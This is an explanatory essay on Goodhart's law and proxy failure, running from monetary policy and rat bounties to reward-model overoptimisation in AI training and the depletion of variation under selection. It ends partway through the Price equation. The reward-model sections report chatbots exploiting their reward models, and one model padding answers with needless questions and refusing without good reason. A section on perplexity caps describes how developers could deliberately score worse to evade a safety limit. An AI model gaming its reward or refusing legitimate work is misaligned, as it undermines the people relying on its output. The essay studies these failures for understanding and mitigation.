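# Goodhart's law and the loss of variation: how optimising a proxy can use up what later problems need

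## Goodhart's law and its classic statements

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist at the Bank of England, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Psychologists, anthropologists, biologists and computer scientists have since found versions of it in their own fields, and some writers described the idea before Goodhart did.

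Suppose a car dealer wants profit over the years but pays the sales staff for each car they sell in a month, because cars are easy to count and nobody can observe one salesperson's share of long-term profit in a month. The staff cut prices to close sales before the month ends, and they sell some cars at a loss, so the number of cars sold goes up without an increase in profit.

The dealer's *goal* is what the dealer wants, here lasting profit. Goals are often impossible to measure directly. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the goal, here the number of cars. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process favours options that score high on the proxy. A dealer who pays only commission applies much more of it than one who adds a small bonus per car.

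Instead of using pay, the dealer can also keep the people with the highest counts and let the others go. This is *selection*, any process that makes some variants more common because they score higher. Selection acts on *variation*, the differences among the members of a population. The members may be genes, species, scientific methods, ideas or a language model's answers. Here they are salespeople with different ways of selling cars. If they all sold in the same way and equally well, the dealer would have no basis for choosing between them.

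### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Goodhart's remark comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary management, written for the Reserve Bank of Australia. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The regularity linked the amount of money the public held to incomes and interest rates. Economists had estimated equations for this relationship from past data, and the Bank of England hoped to use it to steer the growth of money by changing the interest rate. In 1971 the Bank also lifted its ceilings on bank lending, and within two years money was growing much faster than the equations predicted. This is not a clean test of the law, because the Bank changed the rules of banking at the same time as it began to rely on the equations.

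A later and better-known episode began in 1980, when Margaret Thatcher's government published targets for the growth of broad money (roughly, cash plus bank deposits), on the theory that inflation follows money growth after a delay. The first target was 7 to 11 per cent a year. Money grew at nearly twice the upper figure, yet inflation fell from about 18 per cent in 1980 to under 5 per cent in 1983. Anyone forecasting inflation from money growth would have expected it to rise. The government had dropped the target by 1987.

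Part of the overshoot came from earlier evasion. During the 1970s the Bank penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, and the banks responded by arranging credit that did not show on their balance sheets. When the penalty ended in 1980, that credit returned to the money figures. The figures had therefore been too low for years and then rose too fast, and they did not track what the government cared about in either period.

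Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about how to evaluate social programmes, claimed that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In 1976 he gave the example of school achievement tests. He thought test scores may well be a good indicator of what pupils have learned when teachers aim at general competence. Once the scores become the aim of the teaching, they lose their value as an indicator and also distort the education. He saw similar biases in entrance examinations.

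The second half of Campbell's version goes beyond Goodhart's because it covers damage to the thing being measured as well as to the measure. Tampering with a thermometer makes it useless but doesn't make the patient sicker. When a school drops history to make room for test practice, its test scores become a worse indicator and its pupils are also worse educated. Campbell also claims that corruption increases with use, which is easier to test than a claim about collapse.

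The American economist Robert Lucas had a different target in 1976: the practice of predicting the effects of a new policy from a model fitted to data from the old one. People act on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations, hence their behaviour, hence the very relationships in the model. The standard illustration is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that

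u = u₀ − a(p − pᵉ)

where u is unemployment, u₀ is its ordinary level, p is inflation, pᵉ is the inflation that people expect, and a is some positive number, say 0.5. Only surprise inflation lowers unemployment here, because firms see their prices rise before wages catch up and so they hire. Now imagine decades in which people always expect 2 per cent. The data from those decades trace a neat line: each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. A government takes the line for a menu and holds inflation at 6 per cent, expecting to cut unemployment by two points for good. For a while it gets them. Then people come to expect 6 per cent, the term in brackets falls to zero, and unemployment goes back to u₀ with inflation still at 6.

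In this example, the statisticians measured everything correctly and nobody cheated, but the relationship held only until someone tried to exploit it. Of the later versions of the law, Lucas's is the closest to what Goodhart wrote, and it is quite different from the popular idea of people gaming a metric.

### The popular wording, and who came first

The sentence that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from any of these three. Writing about audits of British universities in 1997, she said, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She credited Keith Hoskin, who had given Goodhart's law as the rule that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in a 1996 book chapter on accountability.

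Strathern's example was the "2.1", the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects a student to get one, the less useful it is for distinguishing between students. Here the spread of the marks shrinks, though the students may differ as much as before.

Hoskin and Strathern widened the law considerably. Goodhart described a tendency in regularities that policymakers use for control. The popular sentence covers any measure and any target, and it omits "tend to". It is literally false, since plenty of targets remain usable measures, but it is reasonable as a warning about what to expect.

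Jeff Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell has a better claim to the law than Goodhart, because versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969. Jerome Ravetz's 1971 book *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems*, which also predates Goodhart's paper, describes how skilled people can game a system whose tasks have complex or subtle aims, meeting their own goals at the expense of the task. Ravetz did not state this as a general law. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) goes back further, to the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1940 described bureaucracies in which officials lose sight of the original purpose of their work.

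### Proxy failure

These separate discoveries could be of one phenomenon with many names or of several that look alike. John and colleagues, who between them work in neuroscience, economics and biology, argue that there is one phenomenon, which they call *proxy failure*. It occurs when some process optimises a proxy and the link between the proxy and the goal weakens or reverses as a result.

The paper opens with a case from Hanoi, where French colonial officials, afraid of bubonic plague, offered a reward for every dead rat in the spring of 1902. Deliveries rose exponentially, but the rat population under the city seemed no smaller. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials began to pay one cent per tail instead and opened the scheme to the general public. Residents brought in thousands of tails. People then noticed live rats without tails, which the catchers had perhaps released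 to breed. Some residents even farmed rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the number of rats in Hanoi surged.

John and colleagues describe every such case with four terms: goal, proxy, regulator and agents. The *regulator* is whatever pursues the goal by giving feedback (the colonial government), and the *agents* are whatever the feedback acts on (the people with the tails). Neither has to be a person. In one of their examples, the regulator is a system in the brain that ranks possible actions, and the agents are the brain's representations of those actions. Bursts of dopamine, a signalling chemical, serve as the proxy for how valuable an action is. An addictive drug raises the signal directly, so the brain overvalues taking the drug. Trial and error is enough to produce this result without any cheating, because a process that keeps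 whatever scores highest will sooner or later find the easiest way to score, whether or not it serves the goal.

John and colleagues think imperfect proxies are almost inevitable in any complex system, for several reasons. The officials could not count the rats continuously, and even if they could, they could not have worked out what to pay each resident. They also could not foresee everything that a bounty would lead people to do. And a regulator that wants to rank its options consistently has, in effect, to put them all on one scale, however many goals it has.

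A pressure towards failure then arises when two conditions hold together. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, and there must be ways to raise the proxy that do not run through the goal. Killing a rat served the officials' goal and also produced a tail. Breeding a rat produced a tail and harmed the goal. Blocking up drains, say, might have served the goal and produced no tails whatever. A bounty on tails pays for the killing and the breeding alike and pays nothing for the drains, so effort drifts towards whichever source of tails is cheapest. John and colleagues suspect that more complex systems offer more such detours, but they present this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested rigorously. (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have sorted the detours into four mechanisms.)

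They are also careful about the word "failure". They modelled the term on "market failure", and like that term it covers partial cases. Several things can hold a proxy near its goal:

- Some proxies inflate and stay informative. If every teacher marks more generously by the same amount, the order of the pupils survives.
- Some signals have such a direct causal tie to the thing they indicate that no agent can fake them. Biologists call these index signals.
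- Some regulators can live with a noisy proxy.
- Something may select among the regulators themselves. A firm that rewards the wrong behaviour loses money, and a peahen that chooses mates badly leaves fewer healthy offspring.

The last of these implies that proxy failure should be mild where bad regulators suffer the consequences of their mistakes, and should last longest in institutions that face few such constraints. The theory does not predict how often proxies fail. John and colleagues compiled a long table of cases, from body counts in the Vietnam War to search-engine rankings, but every case is there because somebody claimed a failure, so the table cannot show how often proxies hold up.

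### A live case: capping AI by perplexity

In November 2026 a proposal from the AI company OpenAI set off an argument about proxies in which both sides foresaw the problem. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. *Perplexity* measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. The *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and perplexity is the base of the logarithm raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

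Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers use this number to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Developers would commit not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had got better at understanding and monitoring what their models do. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, noted that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. OpenAI did publish its own scores, on a logarithmic scale, which fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models.

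Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in it as the basis for a limit, one of which is that developers can game it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the fullest account of this objection. A developer under a cap would want a *bad* score and could get one in many ways without weakening the final product, such as by changing how the learning rate falls near the end of training, adding a second training objective, or letting the test text drift away from the kind of text the model trained on. Customers do not pay for low perplexity, so the bad score costs the developer almost nothing. But to look weak on broad tests of ability, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

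Two days before Kaplan's reply, the forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) made the same objection with a cruder example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They imagined a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. An auditor would catch that, but if a company switched to a different training objective or split text into pieces in some odd way, it might be unclear whether that counted as gaming. They still favour the cap because they think it would slow development, people would probably notice gross cheating, and the companies could then amend the standard.

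Even honest perplexity scores are not directly comparable between different companies' models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. A naive comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any fixed limit.

Kaplan makes a separate objection that pretraining loss cannot measure the ability a model gains from later reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well. The figures that 机器之心 and others took from Kaplan's post clearly show this gap. The capability scores are from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

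| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. The proxy was incomplete from the start; nobody had gamed it, because nobody had yet proposed a limit. Pachocki had himself named advances outside pretraining as a difficulty. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the gap for models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75. If that carried over to the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

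As of early December no company has adopted such a cap, so the gaming is still a forecast, and Kaplan's forecast comes from a competitor of the company that proposed the cap. The forecast is credible, though, because a binding limit would meet the two conditions that John and colleagues name. It would have large consequences for developers, and they could get a poor score in many ways without weakening the final model.

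### From a broken proxy to lost variation

These statements all describe how the link between a number and a goal fails, but they don't cover what happens to the options that scored low.

In another version of the car dealer example, the monthly count always tracks profit perfectly, and nobody sells at a loss. Each year the dealer keeps the top sellers and hires people who sell like them to replace the rest. One of those replaced is the only person on the staff who understands vans, which hardly anyone in town is buying. Later, builders who want vans start moving into the area, and the dealer no longer has that expertise.

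Proxy failure and loss of variation can each happen without the other. Staff on commission, for example, may all learn to slash prices at the end of the month. The proxy then fails badly, but no variation is lost, because the same people still work there and will still have the same mix of skills if the pay scheme changes.

That second possibility needs its own argument. It has four premises:

1. **Proxies are incomplete.** A proxy leaves out part of what matters for the goal, and in particular it leaves out how well each option would do in conditions that have not yet arrived.
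2. **Selecting on a proxy removes variation.** Variants that score low become rarer, and some disappear.
3. **Some of that variation has later value.** When the problem changes, a variant that scored low may be the one that works.
4. **Lost variation is hard to restore.** Getting it back costs much more than keeping it would have, or nobody can get it back at all.

If all four hold, optimising a proxy can use up what later problems need, even while the proxy and the goal are still rising together.

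The argument depends on every premise. If the proxy took full account of the future, the van specialist would score highly and the dealer would keep her. If selection left the low scorers in place, there would be no loss. If no builders ever came, the loss would do no harm. And if the dealer could hire another van specialist within the week, he would only have to pay for a job advertisement.

Of the premises, incompleteness has the most general support, since John and colleagues' point about prediction applies to any regulator that cannot foresee the future. The removal of variation has partly mathematical support, because selection can change a population's average only where its members differ. But the mathematics does not determine how fast those differences disappear, or whether mutation, immigration or new ideas replace them. Whether the lost variants would have been useful, and how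 hard it would be to get them back, are empirical questions with different answers for different populations. A breeder may be able to recover an old variety of wheat from a seed bank, but cannot recover one that nobody stored and nobody still grows.

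## When optimising a proxy harms the goal

Every proxy leaves something out, but this often does little harm. Screening people by blood pressure misses some heart disease but still saves lives. So the first premise, that proxies are incomplete, does not by itself show that optimising them is dangerous. As we optimise a proxy, the goal may keep rising, but by less than we would expect from the proxy. It may also rise and then level off, lose part of the gain, or end up lower than if we had done nothing. People call all of these outcomes Goodhart's law, but evidence that one occurs does not establish that the others do.

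### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the cases by what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal G and so accepts every option whose measured score M is above a threshold.

The mildest mechanism is *regressional*, in which M = G + noise and the noise follows a bell curve. An option with a very high score probably has both a high G and an error in its favour, so on average its G is lower than its score. A firm that hires the applicant with the best interview gets someone good, but usually not as good as the interview suggested. Only a perfect measure would avoid this, but that applicant is still likely to be better than one who interviewed badly.

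In the *extremal* mechanism, selection pushes scores into a range where nobody has checked how the proxy relates to the goal. In the model, G = M + x while M is at or below some value a, and G = M + y above it. Someone who has only seen scores below a will learn x and keep using it above a. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a storm damage formula that works in ordinary gales fails in a hurricane. A straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve can fail in the same way beyond that stretch.

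The *causal* mechanism arises only when the regulator changes the world instead of choosing among the options already in it. Windmill builders may accurately model where the wind blows hardest, but if they build enough windmills there, the wind will slow. Similarly, scores on two school tests may be correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, pupils differ less in that skill, and a score on one test becomes a worse guide to the other. More crudely, the teacher can alter the marks, which changes M but not G.

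The *adversarial* mechanism arises from other people who have their own goals. The regulator selects on M = G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is something irrelevant that also raises the score. An agent who knows this selects first, on the agent's own goal multiplied by X. For example, if a school judges textbooks partly by their thickness, a publisher who has noticed will submit books that are both thick and profitable, and the school will buy them. Manheim and Garrabrant also count as adversarial the (possibly legendary) bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras, much as the bounty in Hanoi led people to breed rats.

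Regressional noise only makes the real gain smaller than the gain in the score. The other mechanisms can harm the goal, but they don't necessarily do so. For example, the pupils who learned test-taking may be no worse educated than before.

### When errors have heavy tails

That verdict on noise holds for bell curves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked what happens with other kinds. They write

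M = G + ξ

where ξ is the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. At first they assume that ξ is independent of G, and they let the regulator accept an ever smaller fraction of top scorers.

If both G and ξ follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected goal of an option with score m is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

With equal variances, an option that scores 2 has an expected goal of 1, and an option that scores 4 has an expected goal of 2. On average, half of each extra point is luck, but the expected goal keeps rising with the score. As the bar for accepting options rises, the correlation between M and G among the accepted options falls towards zero, though extremely slowly. This happens because, under a bell curve, most options that clear a very high bar barely clear it, so their scores are nearly equal and the small differences between them are a poor guide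 to which is best. As a group, they are still better than any group chosen with a lower bar.

Now let the goal lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a power law, in which the chance of an error larger than x shrinks only as a power of x. As the bar rises, the average goal first climbs towards 1, then falls to one half, the same as picking at random. If the bar is 50, an option needs an error of at least 49 to clear it, because the goal contributes at most 1. Errors that large are almost as likely for bad options as for good ones.

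On the way down, the correlation among the top scorers turns negative. A bad option needs a slightly larger error than a good one to clear the bar, and when errors follow a power law, options that need larger errors overshoot the bar by more on average. If the bar is 10 and the exponent of the power law is 4, a worthless option that clears the bar scores 15 on average, and a perfect one scores 14.5.

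Errors with an exponential distribution fall in between. If they average 0.1, the goal rises to about 0.9 and stays there however hard the regulator selects.

The tail of the goal's distribution matters too. When the goal and the proxy's errors both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers approaches 1, so the proxy becomes *more* reliable as selection gets stricter. When the errors have the heavier tail, the reversal does occur, but perhaps only under very strict selection. In one case El-Mhamdi and Hoang plotted, where the proxy was almost perfect, it appeared only when the regulator accepted about one option in four million. A computer search might be that selective, but a hiring committee never will be.

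In all these cases the worst outcome is that selection becomes useless. For selection to do worse than a random pick, the errors have to depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed such a case, in which the errors have the heaviest tail where the goal is lowest. As the bar rises, the average goal falls without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal. They call this "infinite" Goodhart. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, gave another example, in which options with a low goal tend to have large errors. A high bar selects options with large errors, so the average goal sinks to its minimum. The same would happen to a shop that stocked whatever its customers had seen advertised most, in a town where the worst products had the biggest advertising budgets. In the paper's example the goal sinks *faster* when the errors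 have a lighter tail, so heavier tails are not always worse once errors and goal are linked. If the goal and the error follow bell curves, the average goal keeps rising even when the two are linked, as long as the goal varies more than the error does.

The two papers use the word "strong" differently. In the 2024 paper, it means that the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among top scorers. The 2025 paper uses it for cases where the goal goes to its minimum, and labels the 2024 paper's main "strong" case "weak".

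| Goal and errors | Goal under extreme selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bell curves | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Goal between 0 and 1, independent power-law errors | Rises, then falls back to its average | Strong | Weak |
| Errors largest where the goal is low | Falls to its minimum, or without limit if it has none | Infinite | Strong |

A proxy's error can easily become linked to the goal when the thing being selected changes its surroundings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a simple recommender system whose users' tastes drift towards whatever it shows them. The measure of user satisfaction underestimated this drift. Across all the versions, it had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, so most people would call it a good proxy. Yet the version with the best measured score (61,099) had a true score of 986,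 when the best available true score was 56,539. The simulation is a toy model, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer it as compelling evidence about real systems.

### When the proxy leaves something out

*Constructing Goodhart* argues that trade-offs explain the harm from optimising a proxy better than random error does, and that the harm appears mostly in systems that somebody has already partly optimised. It uses the old story of a Soviet nail factory that planners judge by the number of nails it makes, although the value of the output also depends on their size and strength. Buying another machine raises the number and harms nothing. Using a smaller mould also raises the number, but it shrinks the nails, which is an improvement only if they were too big to begin with. A factory that people have run sensibly for years has already made the improvements that involve no trade-off, so making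 more nails means making them too small or too weak.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns the idea into a theorem. In its model, the world has several attributes that people value, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy includes only some of the attributes. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase an included attribute, and raise the proxy, so optimisation would not yet have converged.

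Their example is a website that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy is revenue plus engagement. Suppose the site starts at 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. Optimising the proxy can at first raise the total, up to 20 when all four are at 5. The total then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero.

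Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under a certain condition, optimising any such proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y cannot go below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True value is x + y, and the proxy is happiness alone. Optimising the proxy always ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, which is a loss for a world that started at 3 and 3 but a small gain for one that started at 2 and 2. The condition holds in both worlds, so it is too weak to guarantee harm. It is too strong because it excludes any scale of value with a lower limit, and proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

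Neth replaces it with two simpler conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds when the best achievable world has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. In that case, the world that maximises the proxy is not the best one. *Actual Balance* holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and any achievable world in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than today's. In that case, optimising the proxy for long enough is worse than doing nothing. Actual Balance is the one to check in practice, and it is often plausible, since most people would not trade all the beauty in the world for a bit more happiness.

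These results concern the long run and don't show how soon optimising the proxy starts to harm the goal. They also assume an optimiser with enough control to deplete the omitted attributes completely, which few institutions have. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose to keep changing the proxy so that it tracks whichever attributes currently matter most and least. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true value, and people use proxies because they cannot do that.

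### How general is the harm?

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein claims that optimising a proxy effectively enough will make the goal worse, and often much worse than if nothing had been done. He calls this the strong version of Goodhart's law, and his model for it is overfitting. A program meant to label new photographs has to be trained on old ones. As training continues, its score on the old photographs keeps improving, but its accuracy on new ones improves, stalls and then often declines, because the program has begun to learn quirks of the old photographs. Sohl-Dickstein thinks the same thing happens to schools, markets and governments as they become more efficient at hitting their targets.

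His own demonstration complicates the claim. When he fitted curves to ten data points, a curve with 4 adjustable numbers passed smoothly near the points, one with 10 hit every point but swung wildly in between, and one with 10,000 hit every point and stayed smooth. Overfitting was worst when the model had just enough capacity for the task, and adding much more capacity eliminated it. The analogy is also limited because overfitting comes from having too few examples and more examples reduce it, whereas the planners could not learn the size of the nails from any number of additional nail counts.

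Some errors in a proxy do no harm however hard it is optimised, such as when every teacher inflates marks equally. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), drawing on an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, lists several ways optimisation can affect the goal. Performance on the goal can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or decline and then improve. Knowing that a proxy is imperfect is not enough to predict which of these will happen.

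*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that strong failure is nevertheless the plausible default for general-purpose AI. According to the paper, training never produces exactly the objective that developers wrote down, and what they wrote down is never exactly what they meant. The paper argues that this gap is harmless only under narrow conditions and that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to harm the goal, so developers need to limit optimisation. This argument supports caution where mistakes are irreversible, but it is weaker support for the prediction that strong failure is the default, because being unable to rule out such a point is not evidence that it is near.

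In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy harms the goal. They trained programs in thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, on proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, so the fall is common but not the rule. They drew the rewards at random, so this figure is not an estimate for rewards that people design with care, or for people who game them.

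Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. They represent every possible way of behaving as a point in a many-sided solid, and every reward as a direction. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction. While the point is inside the solid, this also raises the true reward, provided the two rewards' directions are less than a right angle apart. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, which may lower the true reward. As in the nail factory, the harm starts once the proxy can no longer be improved without giving something up. They also derived a rule for when to stop training, given a limit on the angle between the two directions. The rule prevented the fall in true reward every time, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the kind of world.

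### Reward models

Companies that train chatbots regularly face this problem. They cannot have people judge millions of answers, so they use a sample of human judgements to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

The classic experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they let one large reward model play the part of the human and called its scores "gold". Smaller reward models learned from its verdicts and served as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n*, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With both methods the gold score rose and then fell while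 the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from where they started (it is the square root of a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

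Larger reward models and more training data both improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues also point out that independent bell-curve errors could not have produced these results, because the gold score would then have to rise whenever the proxy score did. So either the errors had a different distribution or another mechanism caused the results.

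*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen with an example of three answers. A model gives two ordinary answers, with true quality 0.9 and 0.6, 49 per cent of the time each, and an odd answer, with true quality 0.4, 2 per cent of the time. The reward model ranks the two ordinary answers correctly but gives the odd one the highest reward because of an irrelevant feature. Anyone who checks the reward model on typical answers will find that it tracks quality, but strong optimisation then moves the model towards the odd answer.

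Gao and colleagues used a model as their gold standard and studied language models of the GPT-3 generation, but the pattern has persisted. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on human preferences, without a reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it where the reward comes from a written checklist. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 of training and was lower by step 600, while the proxy climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

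Developers can reduce this harm by changing how they train a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI company Reflection AI in November 2026, describes how the company trained its first open model, Beam, to be helpful in conversation. A reward model compared each of Beam's answers with a fixed answer from another model on nine attributes, such as correctness, coverage, focus and tone. To track progress, the company used a separate automatic judge to rate Beam on conversations kept out of training. Under the first training recipe, Beam's rating peaked early and then collapsed as it exploited the reward model. Under the second, the rating levelled off early. Under the final recipe, it rose throughout and finished above all the earlier runs.

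Between the first recipe and the second, Reflection AI switched to stronger judges and better answers for Beam to beat. Between the second and the last, it added penalties for particular tricks. The reward model scored long answers more highly, so the company subtracted a penalty for length. Beam had also started asking needless follow-up questions, so one extra grader penalised this padding and another penalised answers that held back, for instance by asking for clarification or refusing without good reason. Because several things changed at once, readers can't tell from the report which mattered most.

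The company also collected new human judgements every two weeks, on answers from the latest version of the model, and used them to recalibrate its judges. It regards these labels as its main defence, since only people who see the model's current behaviour can reliably notice that the reward has drifted from what they want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time. Recalibration seems to have been enough for Beam. The automatic judge predicted that people would prefer Beam to a competing model, GLM-5.2, 56.5 per cent of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3 per cent of the time.

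The fresh labels also showed that people's priorities changed as the model improved. When they rated early, weak versions, they cared most about whether an answer covered everything they had asked about. With later versions, they cared less about coverage and more about whether the answer stayed on point. Reflection AI could not have learned this from its first batch of labels, however large, because the answers that brought out the new preference did not exist yet.

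## Why selection uses up the variation it works on

Fixing a proxy does not bring back the options that selecting on it has already eliminated. Geneticists have worked out how fast selection eliminates options, because breeding and natural selection are the oldest and best-measured cases of selection. In their work the score is *fitness*, the rate at which a type multiplies.

### Where the gain comes from

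Suppose a population contains several types, and each multiplies at its own constant rate. Type i makes up a share pᵢ of the population and grows at the rate fᵢ, while the population as a whole grows at the average rate f̄ = Σ pᵢfᵢ. The share of type i then changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

This is the *replicator equation*. Types that beat the average become more common and the others become rarer. (An equation of the same form describes some kinds of model training.)

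Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, derives from it how fast the average itself rises. Since the rates fᵢ are constant, f̄ can change only because the shares change:

df̄/dt = Σ fᵢ(dpᵢ/dt) = Σ pᵢfᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

The advantages over the average must themselves average out to zero, so Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = 0. Subtracting f̄ times this sum therefore changes nothing, and it leaves

df̄/dt = Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)² = Var(f)

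Mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. If all the types are equally fit, that variance is zero and selection does not change the mean.

Average fitness can never exceed the fitness of the best type, so the total gain cannot exceed the gap between that type and the starting average. The total gain also equals the variance added up over time, so the variance has to shrink towards zero. Selection ends when the fittest type has taken over (lecture notes, *Population Genetics and Evolution*, 2018).

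The arithmetic is easiest to follow if generations are separate and fitness now means the number of offspring each individual leaves. A type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the mean fitness. The mean rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. For example, if types A, B and C have fitness 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and each starts with a third of the population, their shares after t generations are in the ratio 1 : 1.1ᵗ : 1.2ᵗ.

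| Generation | A | B | C | Mean fitness | Variance in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.100 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 10.2% | 26.5% | 63.3% | 1.153 | 0.0045 |
| 20 | 2.2% | 14.6% | 83.2% | 1.181 | 0.0020 |
| 50 | 0.01% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 1.199 | 0.0001 |

By generation 50 the population has made nearly all the progress it can, and about 2 per cent of the original variance is left.

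Now suppose that conditions change, so that A has a fitness of 1.2 and C has 1.0. In an infinitely large population, A would recover and be as common as C after another 50 generations. But a real population consists of whole individuals. In a population of 1,000, the expected number of A falls below one at about generation 38 and is 0.1 by generation 50, so A has probably died out. If it has, selection cannot bring it back, even though the new conditions favour it.

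Variance can rise before it falls. If C begins at 1 per cent and A makes up the rest, the variance in fitness grows about 25-fold until the two are equally common, then declines. Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari (2025), in *Cumulants, Moments and Selection*, give the general rule that, when selection is the only force, the variance in growth rates rises for as long as their distribution is skewed towards high values. The variance rises because a rare type becomes more common, not because selection adds new types.

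### What Fisher's theorem does and does not say

The *Price equation*, named after the American scientist George Price, extends this calculation from fitness to any trait z, such as body weight. From one generation to the next,

change in mean z = Cov(f, z)/f̄ + E*(Δz)

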